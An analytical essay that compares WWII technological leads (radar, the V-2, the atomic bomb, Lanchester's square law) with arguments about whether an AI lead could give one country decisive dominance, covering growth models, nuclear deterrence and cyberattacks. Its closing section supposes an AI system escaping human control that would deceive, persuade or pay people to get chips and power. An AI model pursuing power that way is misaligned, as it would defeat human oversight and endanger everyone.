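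Several of these technologies could partly substitute for one another. Radar could find some of the submarines that codebreakers missed, and shore-based bombers could do some of the work of carriers. The Allies could probably have lost any one of these technologies and still won, though later and with heavier losses, but they could hardly have won with none of them.

Paine thinks American shipbuilding was arguably more important than any of this technology, whereas Overy writes that innovation won the war at sea "before sheer numbers came to matter". Shipbuilding allowed the Allies to absorb their losses, but they needed better weapons and tactics to sink 41 submarines in a month. Without them, the Allies would have faced a growing U-boat fleet and had to keep building ships faster than it could sink them. Perhaps they could have done so, but the invasion of France would probably have had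 to wait.

Britain may also have been further from defeat than Paine suggests. The historian David Edgerton, in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, calculates that the real value of British imports in 1943 and 1944 was above the prewar level, although their volume had fallen. The British saved cargo space by importing steel instead of iron ore, and meat and cheese instead of animal feed. In the same book, Harrison describes the economist Mançur Olson's general explanation that no particular good is essential, because a country can usually meet its essential uses in more than one way. This is a problem for the takeaway game, which assumes that nobody adapts to the loss.

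### How much better would a weapon have to be?

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model in the First World War that sets quality against numbers. Suppose that forces of size A and B are fighting. Each unit of A destroys enemy units at a rate α, and each unit of B does so at a rate β. Then:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Multiplying the first equation by αA and the second by βB makes both right-hand sides −αβAB, so αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. A wins if αA² is larger than βB², which means a force's strength is its quality times the square of its numbers.

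A larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so under the square law its strength grows with the square of its numbers. If 1,000 aircraft fight 4,000 of equal quality to the end, the larger side wins with about 3,873 left. To match the larger side, each of the 1,000 would have to be sixteen times as effective. From 1942 to 1944, the Allies built 2.6 times as many combat aircraft as the Axis and 4.7 times as many tanks. To offset these numbers under the square law, the Axis would have needed aircraft about seven times as good and tanks about 22 times as good.

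The model assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit and moves to a new target once it has destroyed the last one. It also assumes that quality stays constant and that nobody retreats or receives reinforcements. If soldiers fight one to one, or fire blindly into an area, a side outnumbered four to one needs four times the quality rather than sixteen. A war is also many battles, and in 1940 Germany beat several countries in turn without facing their combined forces. German quality wasn't constant either, since pilots got worse as fuel ran out. The factor of sixteen doesn't measure what Germany needed in 1944, but it shows why a moderately better tank or fighter was unlikely to be enough.

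### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb was far more destructive than any earlier bomb. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that it would have taken 220 B-29s with ordinary bombs to do the damage that one B-29 did with an atomic bomb at Hiroshima. Lanchester's model describes forces that shoot at each other, so it doesn't really apply to bombing a city, but an advantage of that size could plainly outweigh a large difference in numbers. The atomic bomb is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that a technical edge can't decide a war.

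But the side with the larger economy built the bomb. According to O'Brien's reviewer, the V-2 cost Germany about the same share of its economy as the Manhattan Project cost the United States. By 1944, the American economy was 3.4 times the size of Germany's, so the same share bought far more. The Americans could also risk failure. Harrison points out that nobody could be sure the bomb would work, and the Allies kept building ordinary weapons in huge quantities in the meantime.

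Japan was also losing badly before August 1945. American submarines, aircraft and mines had cut it off from most of its oil and raw materials, and bombers had burned much of its cities. The atomic bomb may have determined when Japan surrendered and how many more people died first, but Japan would have had no prospect of winning even if the United States had not used it.

Historians still disagree about whether the bomb or the Soviet attack ended Japan's resistance. Those who emphasize the Soviets point out that Japan had not surrendered after dozens of its cities were destroyed, and that its leaders were hoping Moscow would help them negotiate better terms. The Soviet declaration of war on August 8 ended that hope. Those who emphasize the bomb point out that the emperor mentioned it when he announced the surrender. The bomb also undermined the army's plan to make an invasion so costly that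 the Americans would offer a compromise, since they might no longer need to invade. The timing makes the two causes very hard to separate. When Japan's war council met on August 9 to discuss surrender, Hiroshima was in ruins and Soviet troops were already in Manchuria, and news of Nagasaki arrived during the meeting. The council still split evenly over what terms to accept, and the emperor had to decide. O'Brien thinks the strategic effect of the atomic bombings was ambiguous and gives more weight to the destruction of Japanese shipping.

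A better test of whether the bomb could decide a war would have been one in which the side that had it was losing, or at least not clearly winning. Harrison suggests a case like this in arguing that the Eastern Front mattered. If the Soviet Union had been defeated, he writes, the war would have dragged on, and President Truman would have had the bomb in very different circumstances, with consequences nobody can know.

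## How does a lead in AI differ from a lead in rockets and jets?

Each of Germany's new weapons did one job. Improving the V-2 did nothing for the Luftwaffe's fuel supply or the Type XXI submarine's hydraulics. People who expect a lead in AI to be decisive think AI could do the research, planning and labor behind every weapon, and behind most other things an economy makes. The closest German equivalent would have been a sudden jump in what all the country's engineers and factories could do.

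### The case for a decisive lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country could make up for falling behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles with strengths elsewhere, but not for falling behind in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade.

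His main historical evidence was the Gulf War of 1991. By his figures, the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and no real advantage in numbers, and it lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, and that even a few months could be enough if AI was improving very quickly.

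A loss ratio of nearly a hundred tanks to one far exceeds the sixteenfold edge in quality that a side outnumbered four to one needs under Lanchester's square law. The Gulf War shows that technology can outweigh numbers. But the coalition's members were also far richer than Iraq, their aircraft had bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before the ground attack, and their only aim was to free Kuwait. Saddam Hussein stayed in power until 2003, when the United States removed him, winning the battles within weeks but then fighting insurgents for years.

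*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. It distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without touching their nuclear deterrents, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could negate the deterrents too. Only the second comes close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. The paper compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. That example supports Paine's argument better than the paper's, because Cortés took the Aztec capital with tens of thousands of indigenous allies, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders.

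The phrase "wonder weapons" has also come back into use, without irony. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee based on a RAND paper, lists them as the first problem. His example is a cyberattack so complete that the victim can't retaliate in kind. His second problem is a broader shift in national power, where he cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's finding that adopting a technology has usually mattered more than inventing it first. If that holds for AI, the country with the first wonder weapon may not benefit most.

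### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Suppose a state produces a quarter as much as its rivals, which was Patel's figure for the Axis. Its output then doubles every year while theirs grows by 3 percent. After t years, the ratio of its output to theirs is:

¼ × (2 ÷ 1.03)^t

The state's output matches its rivals' when t = ln 4 ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.03), or after about 2.1 years. After five years it is about seven times theirs. If the state's output grew by 10 percent a year instead, matching its rivals would take 21 years.

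This works only if the rivals fail to follow. If their output also starts doubling after one year, the state's output rises from a quarter of theirs to just under half, then stops gaining on it. With a head start of six months, it would reach only about a third.

Growth that fast would also be new. Frontier economies have doubled roughly every 30 years, and Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* calls even 30 percent a year "wholly unprecedented". To double yearly, an economy would need AI and robots that can do nearly all human work, because otherwise the tasks left to people would limit growth. It would have to put much of its output into more chips, robots and factories, and those would have to reproduce themselves within about a year. Supplies of energy and raw materials would have to keep pace, and governments would have to permit the construction. *Explosive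 growth from AI automation* (2023) explains that economists take the possibility seriously because a country could manufacture more AI, which it can't do with workers. The review also examines bottlenecks, regulation and people's preference for human work as reasons such growth might not happen.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth that keeps accelerating. In its simplest model, an economy of size Y grows at a rate proportional to Y, so that dY/dt = kY². An economy that starts at Y₀ then follows:

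Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

An economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so the leader's advantage keeps growing even if everyone has the same technology. Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could raise the US share to about 70 percent, based on an analogy with Britain's rise in the industrial revolution.

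The essay treats copying as the most serious objection. AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where much of the world's machinery and labor is, so many of the new robots and factories would probably end up there. Forethought concludes that one country could outgrow the rest only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the effort would most likely come from a bloc of the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, extending their export controls on AI chips. So the economic route to dominance depends on an alliance, much as Paine would expect.

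In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND economist Sytsma (2026) modeled when a temporary lead becomes lasting by simulating two competing economies 4,000 times and giving one a head start of 3 to 24 months. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of the runs. In half of all runs, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years, and 96 percent of those cases involved an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI.

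These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew each parameter evenly from a wide range. The range for how strongly a technology gap feeds on itself runs from −0.3 to 0.5 a year, and any value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion, so about five-eighths of the runs had one by assumption. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, only 82, about 5 percent, reached the hundredfold gap. The model also leaves out alliances and assumes that AI can replace human labor perfectly. It is most useful for showing how much the outcome depends on whether there is an intelligence explosion. Once the leader was five times richer, the strictest denial of technology and hardware that Sytsma tried prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs without an explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one.

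### Factories, energy and time to deploy

The Me 262 waited two years for an engine that Germany could mass-produce. A company can copy a finished AI model onto more computers in hours, so deployment could be much faster where thinking is the only thing missing. But those computers require chip plants and data centers. The construction times Sytsma collected range from 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant and from 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data center, which also needs a lot of electricity. No country makes advanced chips by itself, so a state that broke with its partners would have to recreate the work of companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

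Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, draws a related distinction in *New Tech, Old Traps*, a 2026 podcast from Texas National Security Review. A railgun or missile acts on the enemy directly, while AI helps people coordinate the things that do. An AI system could design a better drone, but an army would still need the drones. AI can still be important. Lin compares it to the assembly line and the shipping container, and he says the container cut the cost of shipping by a factor of 100.

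Lin is more skeptical about predictions of decisive advantage. American officials have described railguns, hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons as transformational, and he thinks they had to, because nobody funds a program that promises to do "a little bit better". He also warns of the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a breakthrough will settle a contest for good when the other side can still respond. Nazi propaganda about the V-weapons shows both the overselling and the fallacy. Lin's argument is a good reason to discount promises from officials and companies, but it can't show that AI in particular will disappoint.

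The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century even though Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time. America's advantage was a broad base of mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools and interchangeable parts into many industries over several decades. By this reasoning, a country whose laboratories came second in AI could still gain more from it than the leader.

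Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but expect the pace to depend on how quickly people and organizations change. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the example of a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. According to the essay, use lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are that dangerous. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread so slowly. Its argument is strongest if AI can do the work of adoption itself, such as testing, training and rewriting procedures, which took people decades in Ding's history. Even then, generals and ministers would have to decide how far to trust the AI.

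### Advantages that need no factory

Slow institutions and construction matter least where a small group could use AI directly against computers. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. Such a model could search a rival's software for flaws without anyone having to build a new weapon first.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could confuse or delay a country's missile-warning systems, though he thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack them outright. His evidence is Anthropic's Mythos, a model that has found security flaws in software. Finding flaws is far less than disabling a country, but a software attack would not face the production limits that held back the V-2.

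Codebreaking is another advantage that a state could use at once, as Britain did with Enigma. A state whose AI found weaknesses in its rivals' ciphers might read their messages for a while if it kept the discovery secret. When the rivals changed their methods, it would lose that access, as Britain did for most of 1942.

### How quickly could rivals catch up?

The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the leading companies' public models by some months. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the full gap is wider.

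Rivals in AI have ways to catch up that the Allies didn't have with the V-2. Someone who steals a rocket's plans still has to build the rocket, but someone who steals a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, needs only the chips to run it. Aschenbrenner thought that poor security at American companies made such theft likely. A rival can also pay for access to a model and train its own model on the answers. Forethought adds that the Chinese developers of DeepSeek-R1 copied American companies' training techniques and improved on them.

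A lead of a few months can be enough if the contest is decided in that time. The Allied lead in centimetric radar was short, but it covered the months that decided the Atlantic campaign. The value of a short lead also depends on how much the leader can do in that time. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the Forethought essay argues that spies and copyists work at human speed, so they would not keep up with a country whose research ran 100 times faster than normal. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. But a rival who stole the AI doing the research would speed up as well, provided it had enough chips.

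Rivals could also try to slow the leader down. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that seems close to a strategic monopoly, by hacking it or even bombing its data centers. The British bombed Peenemünde for much the same reason. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that expecting an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives states into an all-out race whether or not the advantage is real.

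### Nuclear retaliation

A nuclear power facing defeat today could destroy the countries defeating it, which Germany couldn't do in 1945. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed this with Luisa Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in November 2025. They think AI can't give any state total dominance while its rivals keep a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of their own. A state with that capability can always threaten to escalate over matters it considers vital, such as its survival. Paine's idea of "death ground" supports this, since a government with nothing left to lose has little reason to hold back.

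Lalwani describes three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, cut the communications that would carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles. Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where seawater blocks radar and background noise covers most of the little sound they make. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors to find their faint traces. But the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine from a decoy. It can also protect mobile launchers on land with netting, dummy vehicles and faster trucks. Many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced AI. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that the researcher Edward Geist similarly thinks AI may help the side that is hiding by making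 deception more effective.

The attacker also needs near-perfect results, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and each attempt was independent, it would have only a 60 percent chance of destroying them all. It couldn't rehearse the attack on the real target. Winter-Levy thinks few leaders would risk their country on an AI system's conclusion that it had found every weapon. He adds that the United States didn't use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union.

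Pimpale replies that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than impossible. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford satellites that detect submarines by their wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to shoot down any missiles that survived the strike. A defender without such AI would pay the old prices for each new missile or silo.

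His cost figures support a smaller change. At two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up 49 to 69 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to eliminate at least two-thirds of what the companies spend on making and launching rockets. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. With a tenfold cut, an interceptor would cost as much as the $1 million missile it was meant to stop, and the attacker would need many of them.

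Rivals could also see thousands of new satellites going up, and they would have years to respond. Winter-Levy is more concerned about improvements they couldn't see, such as AI that suddenly gets far more out of the intelligence a state already collects. If AI advanced faster than rivals could adapt, their weapons could really be vulnerable at times. He still expects armed forces to need time to test a new system and change their plans around it.

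### A company, or the AI itself

Forethought thinks it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to own more than half the world's productive equipment before anyone caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. To pass that in nine months, a company that started with $1 trillion would have to double its equipment every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought estimates one doubling a year just after AI matches human abilities, though it considers faster growth more plausible after an intelligence explosion. The company's own government would also have strong reasons to step in.

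Mitre also lists the possibility of an AI system that acts independently of human control. If such a system sought power for itself, it would still need chips, electricity and factories, and at first it would have to persuade, deceive or pay people to provide them. Slow institutions would hinder it but also protect it, because governments would have to recognize the threat and agree on a response. Theft would be less of a problem for it than for a country, because a stolen copy might share its goals. The system would have no cities or population of its own to lose, so the threat of nuclear retaliation would deter it only while it depended on power plants and data centers that the other side could find and destroy.
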